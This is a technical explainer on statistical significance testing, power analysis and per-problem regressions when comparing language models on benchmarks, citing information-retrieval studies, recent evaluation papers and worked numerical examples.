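Another way to compute the rank sums explains this. Take every pair of problems, including each problem paired with itself, and average the two differences. Ten problems make 55 pairs, and 36 of the averages are positive and 19 are negative, matching the rank sums. The signed-rank test therefore tests whether B usually leads when the differences on two randomly chosen problems are averaged. A pass rate averages over the whole benchmark, where two large losses can outweigh eight small gains.

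A team might care about the first question if, for example, it wants to know whether most users would notice an improvement. But if it reports a gain in pass rate, the signed-rank test does not show whether that gain is real.

### The bootstrap over problems

The bootstrap treats the benchmark as representative of a larger population of similar problems. For the example table, we draw ten problems at random from the ten, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. We keep both models' scores on each drawn problem together, compute B's average lead, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these average leads forms an interval of roughly 7 to 29 points.

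To get a p-value, the shift method subtracts the observed 18-point lead from every redrawn lead, which centers them on zero. It then counts how many of the shifted leads are at least 18 points from zero. Its null hypothesis, like the t-test's, is that the average difference in the population is zero.

| Test | Null hypothesis | p-value for the example table |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap (shift method) | The average difference is zero | 0.002 |
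| Paired t-test | The average difference is zero | 0.016 |
| Sign-flip permutation test | The labels A and B are interchangeable on each problem | 0.031 |
| Signed-rank test | The differences are symmetric around zero | 0.031 |
| Sign test | Gains and losses are equally likely | 0.070 |

The bootstrap's p-value is about an eighth of the t-test's, and its interval is narrower than the t-test's 4 to 32 points. Ten problems rarely include the extremes of a population, so their spread tends to understate the population's spread, and the bootstrap doesn't correct for this. The t distribution's heavier tails allow for the uncertainty. With several hundred problems, the two methods agree unless the models' pass rates differ on very few of them.

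### "The scores are not normal, so use ranks"

Researchers often choose between these tests by running a normality test, such as Shapiro-Wilk, on the scores. If it rejects normality, they switch from the t-test to a rank-based test. Guides for applied researchers encourage this. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research*, for example, suggests the signed-rank test when samples are small and the differences are not normally distributed.

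For pass rates, this reasoning has several weaknesses. The paired t-test uses only the differences between the two models' scores, not the distribution of either model's scores. The differences need not follow a bell curve either, as long as their average would approximately follow one if we repeated the evaluation with other problems. By the central limit theorem, this approximation improves as problems are added. In the example with eight small gains and two large losses, the differences have a skewness of −1.5 (skewness measures lopsidedness and is 0 for a bell curve). With n problems, the skewness of the average is smaller by a factor of √n, so it is about −0.5 with ten problems and −0.15 with 100.

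A normality test can also mislead with both small and large numbers of problems. With ten problems, it has little power and usually does not reject normality, even though this is when the t-test depends most on that assumption. With 500 problems, it will almost certainly reject normality because success rates in tenths cannot follow a smooth curve, but by then the average is usually close to normal.

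Switching tests also changes the hypothesis. The signed-rank test doesn't assume that the average is normally distributed, but it does assume that the differences are symmetric, which skewed data also violate. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* points out that the Mann-Whitney U test, which researchers often choose to avoid assuming normality, is not in general a test of equal means either.

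The t-test can be suitable even when scores take only a few possible values. *Parametric methods outperformed non-parametric methods in comparisons of discrete numerical variables* reports simulations with unpaired samples on short scales such as 0, 1, 2. On the 0, 1, 2 scale, Welch's t-test kept its false-positive rate close to the intended level. The U test was unreliable when the two distributions differed.

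The concern about normality is justified when few problems have non-zero differences or when one or two large differences dominate the average, even if the benchmark is large. If two models disagree on six of 500 problems, the t-test has only six informative observations. The permutation test is safer in such cases because it counts the possible outcomes exactly.

### What search-engine research found

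Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have compared these tests on real data for decades. Their experiments resemble benchmark comparisons because two systems answer the same queries, called topics, and each gets a score between 0 and 1 on every topic.

Smucker and colleagues compared 18,820 pairs of systems entered in five rounds of TREC, a series of search contests, using 50 topics for each pair. For one pair, with average scores of 0.258 and 0.206, the permutation test gave p = 0.014, the t-test 0.015 and the bootstrap 0.011. The signed-rank test gave 0.056, and the sign test gave 0.32 because the system with the higher average scored higher on only 29 of the 50 topics.

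The same pattern held across the 11,986 pairs that remained after Smucker and colleagues removed those on which every test gave p < 0.0001. The p-values from the permutation test, the t-test and the bootstrap typically differed by about 0.01. Those from the signed-rank test differed from each of these by about 0.15, and those from the sign test by about 0.26. They concluded that researchers who report a difference in averages should stop using the signed-rank and sign tests, since a test should use the same statistic as the report.

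Agreement between tests doesn't show which ones are right, because two tests can disagree on individual pairs of systems and still have the same false-positive rate. Measuring error rates requires pairs whose true difference is known. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, simulated such pairs. They fitted a statistical model to the scores of two real systems, including how strongly the scores were correlated across topics, and used it to generate scores for new topics. They gave both systems the same score distribution to measure false positives, and set the true difference between 0.01 and 0.1 to measure power. They computed about 500 million p-values for sets of 25, 50 and 100 topics.

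With 50 topics and a significance level of 0.05, the t-test and the permutation test gave false positives in 5% of comparisons, the expected rate, and the bootstrap did so in 5.9%. At a level of 0.01, the bootstrap's rate was 1.4%. The signed-rank and sign tests gave too many false positives on most measures, and the excess grew with the number of topics. This is probably because the differences between two systems with the same average can still be lopsided, and a test of symmetry detects this more reliably as topics are added.

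The tests with more false positives were not much better at detecting real differences. The t-test, the permutation test and the signed-rank test detected them about equally often, the bootstrap slightly more often, and the sign test less often. Some significant results also favored the worse system. In one setting with 50 topics and a true gap of only 0.01, the t-test was significant in 9.5% of comparisons, and about 7% of these significant results were in the wrong direction. This happened more often with the signed-rank and sign tests.

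One of the measures, precision at 10, is especially relevant to repeated attempts. It is the share of relevant pages among the first ten results, so it takes only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, like a success rate from ten attempts. The t-test and the permutation test kept the intended false-positive rate on this measure. Urbano and colleagues suggest this is because the paired differences are nearly symmetric even though the scores are coarse. They recommend the t-test for averages and the permutation test for other statistics, such as a difference in medians.

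Evidence on the bootstrap is less consistent. *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, another simulation study, found that the bootstrap gave few false positives and had less power than the other tests. Urbano and colleagues object that this study simulated new results on the same topics, while the usual claim is about new topics. Their objection is convincing for generalized accuracy. The two studies therefore measured different error rates, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

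These results come from sets of at least 25 topics. Smucker, Allan and Carterette, in *Agreement Among Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, repeated their comparison with as few as ten topics and found that the permutation test, the t-test and the bootstrap agreed less well. The three p-values for the ten-problem example table also differ, ranging from 0.002 to 0.031. Language models may also produce more zero differences than search engines do, a case these studies did not examine.

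### Normal-approximation intervals on small benchmarks

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the 1.96 rule for error bars, which Miller also uses, is unsafe on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred problems. Such benchmarks are common because expert-written problems are expensive. The AIME mathematics competition, for example, has 15 problems, and MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, has 75.

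When a model passes all n = 20 problems of a benchmark, the estimated standard error of its pass rate s, √(s(1 − s)/n), is zero, so the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the model could never fail. A bootstrap gives the same result, because every redrawn benchmark also contains only passes. When the model misses one or two problems, the normal interval can extend above 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 problems, with one attempt per problem. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 data sets for each rate and size. They then counted how often each interval contained the true rate (its coverage). The 95% normal intervals had 92.5% coverage at 100 problems and lower coverage on smaller benchmarks.

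The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all pass rates. A direct calculation for 100 problems gives a coverage of 94.3% if the true pass rate is 50%, but only 87.7% if it is 95%. The error bar for a leading model on an easy benchmark can therefore be misleading even with 100 problems.

For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements:

- The Wilson interval contains every pass rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, using the standard error that the candidate rate itself implies. A candidate of 90% has a non-zero standard error even if the model passed everything. For 20 passes out of 20, the interval is 84% to 100%.
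- The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all pass rates are equally likely and updates it with the data. After S passes and F failures, the result is a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, and its middle 95% is the interval. For 20 out of 20, it is 83.9% to 99.9%.

They also propose a Bayesian method for two models with one attempt each at the same problems. It has three steps:

1. Draw 10,000 hypothetical cases. Each has a pass rate for A, a pass rate for B and a correlation between their results, which is more often positive than negative.
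2. For each case, compute the probability of the observed counts of problems that both models pass, only A passes, only B passes and neither passes.
3. Redraw the cases in proportion to these probabilities. The middle 95% of the gaps between A and B is the interval, and the share of cases in which B leads is the probability that B is better.

No p-value gives that last probability, which is the figure most teams want. The probability takes a fraction of a second to compute, but it depends on the starting assumptions. Drawing the two pass rates independently implies an expected gap of 33 points before anyone has seen any data, which is a poor description of two variants of the same model.

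In the simulated comparisons, the paired normal intervals and the bootstrap had coverage well below 95% on small benchmarks, while the Bayesian intervals came close. The design favors the Bayesian method because the true pass rates came from the distribution it assumes, so its coverage is correct on average by construction. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals for a single model became too wide on the smallest benchmarks, but their coverage was generally no lower than that of the normal intervals.

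In the simulations more relevant to significance tests, where the two models were equally good, the paired normal intervals had about the same coverage as the Bayesian ones. The Bayesian method was more robust when the models' true pass rates were a few points apart. So the normal approximation is less of a problem for deciding whether two models differ than for estimating the size of the difference.

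Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller about small benchmarks. They accept that normal intervals work on benchmarks with thousands of problems, such as the 5,000 in one of Miller's examples, but see no reason to use them on small ones when the alternatives are as easy to compute. They deliberately give no minimum safe size because it depends on the data. Their case is strong when each model attempts each problem once. With several attempts per problem, success rates take more than two values, so the Wilson and Beta formulas don't apply directly. A Bayesian method would need an extra layer to model how success rates vary between problems, and the paired t-test or permutation test is simpler.

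### How one 2026 paper chose its tests

Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MINDFORGE*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-27B, on records of a stronger model writing whole programs. They compared the trained model with the original in nine settings, always pairing the results by task. The kind of score decided the test:

| Score for each task | Benchmarks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, one run | DeepSWE, RepoZero-C2Rust | Exact McNemar test |
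| A fraction between 0 and 1, one run | ProgramBench, NL2Repo-Bench (two settings) | Signed-rank test |
| Average of three pass/fail runs | SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual, FeatBench | Signed-rank test |

On DeepSWE, the trained model solved 18 tasks that the original failed and failed two that the original solved (p = 0.0004). On ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program without seeing its source code, each task's score is the share of hidden tests that the rebuilt program passes. The trained model averaged 49.5%, and the original averaged 38.0%. The trained model scored higher on 152 tasks, lower on 43 and the same on five, and the signed-rank p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

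Much of this is good practice. Averaging the three runs before testing keeps the task as the unit of analysis, so the extra runs reduce noise without inflating the sample size. Chen and colleagues also report a 95% bootstrap interval for every gain and correct the p-values for the nine comparisons.

The signed-rank test is a questionable choice because the reported gains are differences in averages. The choice of test makes no difference on most of the benchmarks, but two results are borderline. In the harder NL2Repo-Bench setting, the average gain is 4.56 points, with an interval from 0.21 to 8.91, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 points and a p-value of about 0.04. The signed-rank p-value is about 0.002 before correction, calculated from the corrected value. The two p-values could differ this much if small gains outnumber losses but some of the losses are large.

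FeatBench has a similar interval, from 0.22 to 9.68 points, which also implies a p-value of about 0.04. The correction that Chen and colleagues used doubles the second-largest of the nine p-values and doesn't let the corrected value of the largest fall below that result. With a test of the average, both corrected p-values would therefore be about 0.08. Chen and colleagues report all nine improvements as significant at the 0.05 level, but a paired t-test or a permutation test on the average would probably have supported only seven.

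## How many problems and attempts does a comparison need?

A test can miss a real difference because the benchmark is too small. In the harder NL2Repo-Bench setting, the standard error of the trained model's gain was about 2.2 points, so a true gain of four or five points would have missed significance about half the time. Before running a comparison, a team can calculate its power to find out how large a gain it is likely to detect.

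Power depends on how large the true difference is relative to its standard error. At the 0.05 level, a result is significant when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference exceeds that threshold half the time, so the power is 50%. To reach the conventional 80%, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed error falls below −0.84 standard errors 20% of the time. The smallest true difference detectable at 80% power is therefore 2.8 standard errors.

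Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the paired difference between two models with pass rates near 50% on SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per problem. The smallest detectable difference is then 6.3 points. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* puts the smallest detectable difference at 8.8 points for an unpaired comparison. Detecting a gain of 0.8 points, the median rise in the benchmark's top score during 2025, would take about 20,000 problems with one attempt each, even at a pass rate near 80%.

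### Miller's sample-size formula

Miller solves the same rule for the number of problems in a paired comparison:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- z_α/2 is 1.96 for a significance level of 0.05, and z_β is 0.84 for a power of 80%. Their sum squared is 7.85.
- ω² is the data noise that remains after pairing, which is the variance across problems of the gap between the two models' success probabilities.
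- σ_A² and σ_B² are the prediction noise in one attempt by each model, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts per problem.
- δ is the true difference that the team wants to detect, written as a fraction. Halving it takes four times as many problems.

In Miller's first example, ω² is 1/9, there is no prediction noise, and the team wants to detect a 3-point difference. The team needs 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 problems. Miller suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

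The 1/9 comes from his worked example on pairing and should be 1/12, which would lower the answer to about 727. His assumption of zero prediction noise matters more. It holds only if the analyst scores each problem by the probability the model gives to the right answer, which works for some multiple-choice tests. With single pass/fail attempts and σ² = 1/6 for each model, the same formula gives about 3,900 problems. Wang's rule, which reflects how strongly real models' scores correlate, gives about 2,200 at a pass rate near 50% and 1,400 near 80%. A benchmark of 1,000 problems is therefore too small to detect a 3-point difference reliably from single attempts, unless the pass rates are very high or low.

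Miller's second example fixes the benchmark at 198 problems and asks what repeated attempts achieve, with σ² = 1/6 for each model. He reports that going from one attempt per problem to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (His inputs actually give 13.3 and 7.6.)

### Getting the variances

The formula needs estimates of ω² and σ² before the evaluation starts, usually from a pilot. In the example table, the ten paired differences, written as fractions, have a variance of 0.0373. Subtracting the 0.0227 of prediction noise left after ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.0147 for ω². The prediction noise of single attempts, summed over the two models, is ten times 0.0227, or 0.227.

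With these values, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,100 problems with one attempt each, or about 330 with ten attempts each. If the benchmark has only 500 problems, six attempts at each are enough. A real pilot should have many more than ten problems. Even then, Jarmak (2026) advises in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adding a margin, since a small pilot can understate the variance.

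Earlier results can sometimes replace the pilot. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports that a team planning to evaluate a typical new agent on SWE-bench can estimate the noise well enough from the published results of a few earlier entries.

When few problems are likely to be discordant, the bell-curve formula is rough, and simulation is safer. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation for McNemar's test. The analyst assumes a true gap between the two models' pass rates and a share of problems on which the models agree, generates thousands of artificial data sets from those assumptions, and tests each one. The power is the share of data sets with a significant result in the right direction.

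### Spending a fixed budget of attempts

Suppose a team can afford M attempts per model. With K attempts per problem, it can cover n = M/K problems, and the variance of the average paired difference is:

(ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K) / n = (K × ω² + σ_A² + σ_B²) / M

Raising K multiplies the data noise and leaves the prediction noise unchanged. So if new problems cost nothing, one attempt at each of M problems is the best use of the budget. Under Miller's assumptions, the smallest detectable differences are:

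| Attempts per model | All on the same 198 problems | One attempt at each of M problems |
|---|---|---|
| 198 | 13.3 points | 13.3 points |
| 396 | 10.5 points | 9.4 points |
| 792 | 8.8 points | 6.6 points |
| 1,980 | 7.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 19,800 | 6.7 points | 1.3 points |

With unlimited attempts, the middle column levels off at 6.6 points, which a single attempt at each of 792 problems would match. The first ten attempts bring it within a point of that limit.

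How much repeated attempts help depends on how much data noise remains after pairing. For the two training runs that Wang compared on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Ten attempts at each of the benchmark's 500 problems would then give a standard error only about 11% larger than single attempts at 5,000 problems. Wang calculates that 36 attempts per problem would cut the standard error to roughly a quarter of its single-attempt value. Repeated attempts therefore help most when comparing variants of one model, and much less when comparing two models for which different problems are hard.

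New problems are rarely free, since someone has to write them and check the tests. Zhou and colleagues include that cost. If a new problem costs c_p and one attempt costs c_g, the best number of attempts per problem for measuring a single model is:

K = √(P × c_p / (D × c_g))

P is the prediction noise in one attempt, and D is the variance in difficulty between problems. On their LeetCode problems, repeated attempts become worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt, and five attempts per problem are best when it costs about 88 times as much. For a paired comparison of two equally noisy models, ω² replaces D. With Miller's values and a problem that costs 100 times as much as an attempt, about 12 attempts per problem are best.

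The team doesn't need to know the costs precisely. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if problems cost ten times as much as assumed, using five attempts per problem would make the interval only 1.3% wider than the best choice would. If problems cost a tenth as much, the interval would be 9% wider. They add that repeating attempts has a benefit unrelated to precision, since two or three per problem are enough to tell prediction noise from data noise.

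Once a comparison has used every problem in a fixed benchmark, extra calls can only go to repeated attempts or other changes to the design, such as varying the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of allocating a limited number of calls on MMLU. One strategy used every call on a new question, and its error stopped falling once it had used all the questions.

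### What a 164-problem benchmark can detect

The table gives Wang's HumanEval estimates for two typical models with pass rates near 50%. "Averaged" means that each problem's score is the mean of many attempts. The last column, which isn't in Wang's table, gives the true gap that each analysis can detect, calculated as 2.8 times the unrounded standard error.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Observed gap needed for p < 0.05 | True gap detectable with 80% power |
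|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 6 points | 11 points | 15 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, one attempt | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | 3–6 points |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. If a variant is truly 8 points better, a paired test of single attempts has only an even chance of finding a significant difference.

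Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gave unpaired margins of error of about 7 points on HumanEval. Wang points out that, by this method, two models have to differ by about 10 points for the difference to be significant, and many models in the report differed by less.

### Ten runs on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues supply the most detailed measurements of prediction noise in coding agents. They combined three open models with two pieces of agent software and ran each pair ten times at its usual temperature and ten times at temperature zero, 60,000 attempts in all. These are the runs whose best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The table shows the average pass rate and the standard deviation between runs:

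| Model and agent software | Usual temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

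Temperature zero did not reduce the variation for any of the six pairs. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, so the table is weak evidence that temperature zero increases the variation. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 to 15 points, so a team that lowers the temperature to get steadier scores may measure a worse agent than the one it deploys.

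Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most likely next token (a word or part of a word), rounding errors occasionally change the choice. These errors depend on the hardware and on which requests the server processes together. An agent's later steps build on its earlier ones, so one changed token can alter the rest of the attempt. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B at the same Django issue began with the same 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the issue.

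Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs a comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true gain, both in points, then for 80% power at the 0.05 level:

runs per agent = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

| True gain | σ = 0.7 (lowest seen) | σ = 1.5 (median) | σ = 1.8 (highest seen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
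| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median σ, raising the power to 95% for a 2-point gain takes 15 runs per agent instead of nine.

The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because the formula assumes σ is known. If a team has to estimate σ from the same runs, a t-test with two runs per agent detects a 5-point gain only about 45% of the time when σ is 1.5. With nine runs it detects a 2-point gain about 76% of the time, and with ten runs 80%. A better estimate of σ from the per-problem results would recover most of the lost power.

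The calculation covers only noise between runs on the same 500 problems and omits data noise. Thirty-six runs per agent can therefore show a one-point gain in benchmark accuracy, but not necessarily in generalized accuracy. The omission matters less for two variants of one model than for agents with different strengths. If ω² were Miller's 1/9, data noise alone would leave a standard error of 1.5 points, and no number of runs could reliably detect a gain below 4.2 points on other problems of the same kind. For Wang's two training runs, data noise was about a sixth of prediction noise. If the total standard error was near 2.2 points, the standard error from data noise alone would be about 0.4 points, which lowers the limit to about 1 point.

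### Why small comparisons exaggerate

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Suppose a variant is truly 2 points better and the standard error is 2.2 points, which gives a power of about 15%. A gain must be at least 4.4 points to be significant, so every significant gain is more than double the true one, and the average significant gain is about 5.5 points. About 1.5% of the significant results favor the worse model.

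Card and colleagues brought this problem to the attention of language researchers in 2020, calling an exaggerated magnitude a Type M error and a wrong sign a Type S error. They examined GLUE, then a leading set of language-understanding tests. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the 1,725 examples could reliably detect improvements of about 1.6 points or more over the best model, but the improvements papers claimed averaged 0.6 points. They estimated that only 46% of the claims they surveyed came from comparisons with adequate power.

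Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, measured the exaggeration in simulated clinical trials. At 80% power, the average significant result was 1.13 times the true difference. The factor was 1.41 at 50% power, 2.12 at 20% and 2.86 at 10%. The bias comes from discarding non-significant results, so it affects any team that keeps only the variants that pass a test and any literature that includes only significant results.

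Unrepeated results mislead in a similar way. Jarmak describes a single run in which one agent configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, because one task favored it by 0.300. After three runs of each configuration, the lead was 0.0035 and the difference on that task was zero. A team that picks a variant because its first result looked good should estimate the gain from new runs, and from new problems too if the claim is about generalized accuracy.

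### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

A test with 15% power misses a real gain 85% of the time, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that there is no gain. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that an ordinary p-value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it, and recommends confidence intervals or equivalence tests instead.

For an equivalence test, the team chooses a range of differences too small to matter, called the equivalence margin. It then tests whether the true difference is above the bottom of the range and, separately, whether it is below the top. Both tests are significant at the 0.05 level when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the range.

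Devstral-2 with nano-agent has pass rates that differ by 0.3 points between the two temperatures, with a 90% interval from about −0.8 to 1.4 points. If the team had chosen a margin of two points, it could report that the two settings are equivalent on these 500 problems. With one run per setting, the interval would be more than three times as wide and would not fit within that margin. Showing equivalence when the true difference is zero takes about 9% more data than detecting a true difference the size of the margin.

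Some analysts calculate power from the observed difference after a non-significant result. Card et al. and Jarmak advise against this because this power only restates the p-value. A result with p = 0.05 has an "observed power" of about 50% on any benchmark. The calculation is useful when the difference δ is chosen before the results arrive, as the smallest gain that would change the team's decision.

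### Adding runs until p falls below 0.05

If a team gets p = 0.2 and keeps adding runs and retesting until the result is significant, each extra test raises the chance of a false positive. When two variants are equal and the team tests after every run, up to ten runs each, it will find a significant difference at some point in about 19% of comparisons. With no limit on the number of runs, it would eventually find one almost every time.

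*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates a similar case with 200 tosses of a fair coin. Testing after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, and stopping at the first significant result, gave false positives 16.5% of the time instead of 5%.

The error is worse if the team also counts each rerun as a new set of problems. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) considers reruns that all give the same results, as they might at temperature zero. If model B alone passes eight problems and model A alone passes two, the exact McNemar p-value is 0.11. Pooling five identical runs changes the counts to 40 and 10 and the p-value to about 0.00002, although the team has learned nothing new.

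The simplest remedy is to fix the number of problems and runs in advance. A team that wants to check along the way can plan the checks and use a stricter threshold for each. With five equally spaced checks, a threshold of about 0.016 keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

Other methods allow any number of checks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them through a bettor who wagers against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null is true. The bettor's winnings are an e-value, and large winnings are evidence against the null. To test whether model B is better than model A, a team could start with a stake of 1 and run both models on problems in random order, multiplying the stake by 1.4 whenever only B passes and by 0.6 whenever only A passes. If the models are equal, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance that the stake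 ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop and declare B better as soon as the stake reaches 20.

This freedom reduces power somewhat. Nine discordant problems in a row have to favor B before the stake passes 20, while a one-sided exact test with a fixed number of problems needs only five. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that such tests are formally equivalent to methods used in adaptive trials, which allow planned changes partway through. Anytime-valid tests suit long agent benchmarks, where a large difference may be clear after a fraction of the problems and every further attempt costs money.

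## What does an overall pass rate hide?

With enough problems and attempts, a comparison of overall pass rates can show that one model's is higher, but not which problems account for the difference. Suppose two models each pass five of ten problems. If they pass the same five, a team that replaces one model with the other will still have the same problems solved. If each passes the five that the other fails, the replacement will fail every problem the old model solved, although a system with both models could solve all ten. Both models have a 50% pass rate in either case, so the average paired difference is zero and a test of the averages can't tell the two cases apart.

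The average also hides whether a model fails the same problems each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two agents can have the same accuracy when one always fails the same problems and the other fails different ones in each run. A team can send the problems a model would fail to a person only if it can predict which ones they are.

### Updates that fix some problems and break others

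The change in a pass rate after an update is the number of problems newly passed minus the number newly failed, divided by the total number of problems. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted the new failures, which they call negative flips, for updates of small open models. Each version gave one answer per problem at temperature zero. Qwen3's pass rate on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions was 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5's. Qwen3 correctly answered about 428 questions that Qwen2.5 had failed, but it failed 365 (29%) of the 1,245 that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly.

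The same update broke 12% of the earlier successes on HumanEval but only 2.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The figure for MMLU-Pro is high partly because the old model had low confidence in most of the answers that were lost. The models answered the MMLU-Pro questions without writing out any reasoning.

Keeping the old model as a fallback helped little, because it failed some questions that the new one would have got right. In three test cases, Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old model. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one case, stayed level in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third.

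Smaller changes to a model cause flips too. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) compressed a model that answers questions about images by storing each of its weights in four bits. This changed 265 of 9,000 answers but barely changed accuracy. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) describes a small Qwen3 model trained further on medical questions. On four other tasks, 3.56% of its answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, so its average accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points.

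As *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) explains, the flip rate is the sum of these two shares and the change in accuracy is their difference, so a reader who has both figures can calculate the gains and losses. Some papers use the term differently. For example, Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counts changes in a model's most likely next token, which may not affect the final answer.

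Some flips are only prediction noise. If the success rates in the example table were the true ones and model A attempted all ten problems twice, the second time it would fail about 24% of the problems it passed the first time. A flip rate based on one sampled attempt per problem therefore needs a baseline, which a team can get by running the old model twice.

Several attempts per problem show more reliably than one which problems a model has gained or lost. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using ten attempts at each, and then using single answers at temperature zero. The single answers flipped between right and wrong on 329 questions, but a quarter of those flips were not reliable changes by his standard. The single answers also missed 42% of the 425 questions that had reliably changed.

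His standard is lenient, though. He used one error estimate for every question, and the many questions that a version always passed or always failed made that estimate small. By his stated threshold, a change of two passes in ten counts as reliable, but on a question that both versions pass half the time, chance produces a gap at least that large in about half of all comparisons.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 attempts at each of 900 problems. They counted a problem as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant after correction for the number of problems. When they shuffled the attempts between versions, almost no problem met both conditions.

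| Update | Benchmark | Change in pass rate | Problems reliably better | Problems reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
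| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

On all three benchmarks, every update that Xu and Wu measured reliably raised the pass rate on some problems and reliably lowered it on others. The shares of problems that changed are probably higher than on most benchmarks, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many problems that the models pass only some of the time. They rejected GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro for having too few such problems.

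The result in the last row also depends on the scoring rule. IFBench has a strict checker and a loose one that ignores some differences in formatting. The pass rate drops 3.9 points under the strict checker but only 0.04 points under the loose one. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore worse mainly at following the exact format, which matters when software reads the output but hardly matters to someone chatting with the model.

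### When the numbers of attempts differ

Averages can even reverse a comparison if the models made different numbers of attempts at each problem. Suppose A made most of its attempts at an easy problem and B made most of its attempts at a hard one:

| Model | Easy problem | Hard problem | All attempts pooled | Average of the two success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36/40 (90%) | 1/10 (10%) | 37/50 (74%) | 50% |
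| B | 10/10 (100%) | 8/40 (20%) | 18/50 (36%) | 60% |

B does better on both problems, but A's pooled rate is more than twice as high. A two-proportion test on the pooled attempts would favor A (p ≈ 0.0001). The per-problem average puts B ahead by 10 points, though with so few attempts the evidence for that lead is weak (p ≈ 0.12).

This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) explains that it comes from different weights and is not a contradiction. The easy problem has 80% of the weight in A's pooled rate and 20% in B's. Averaging the per-problem pass rates gives each problem the same weight for both models.

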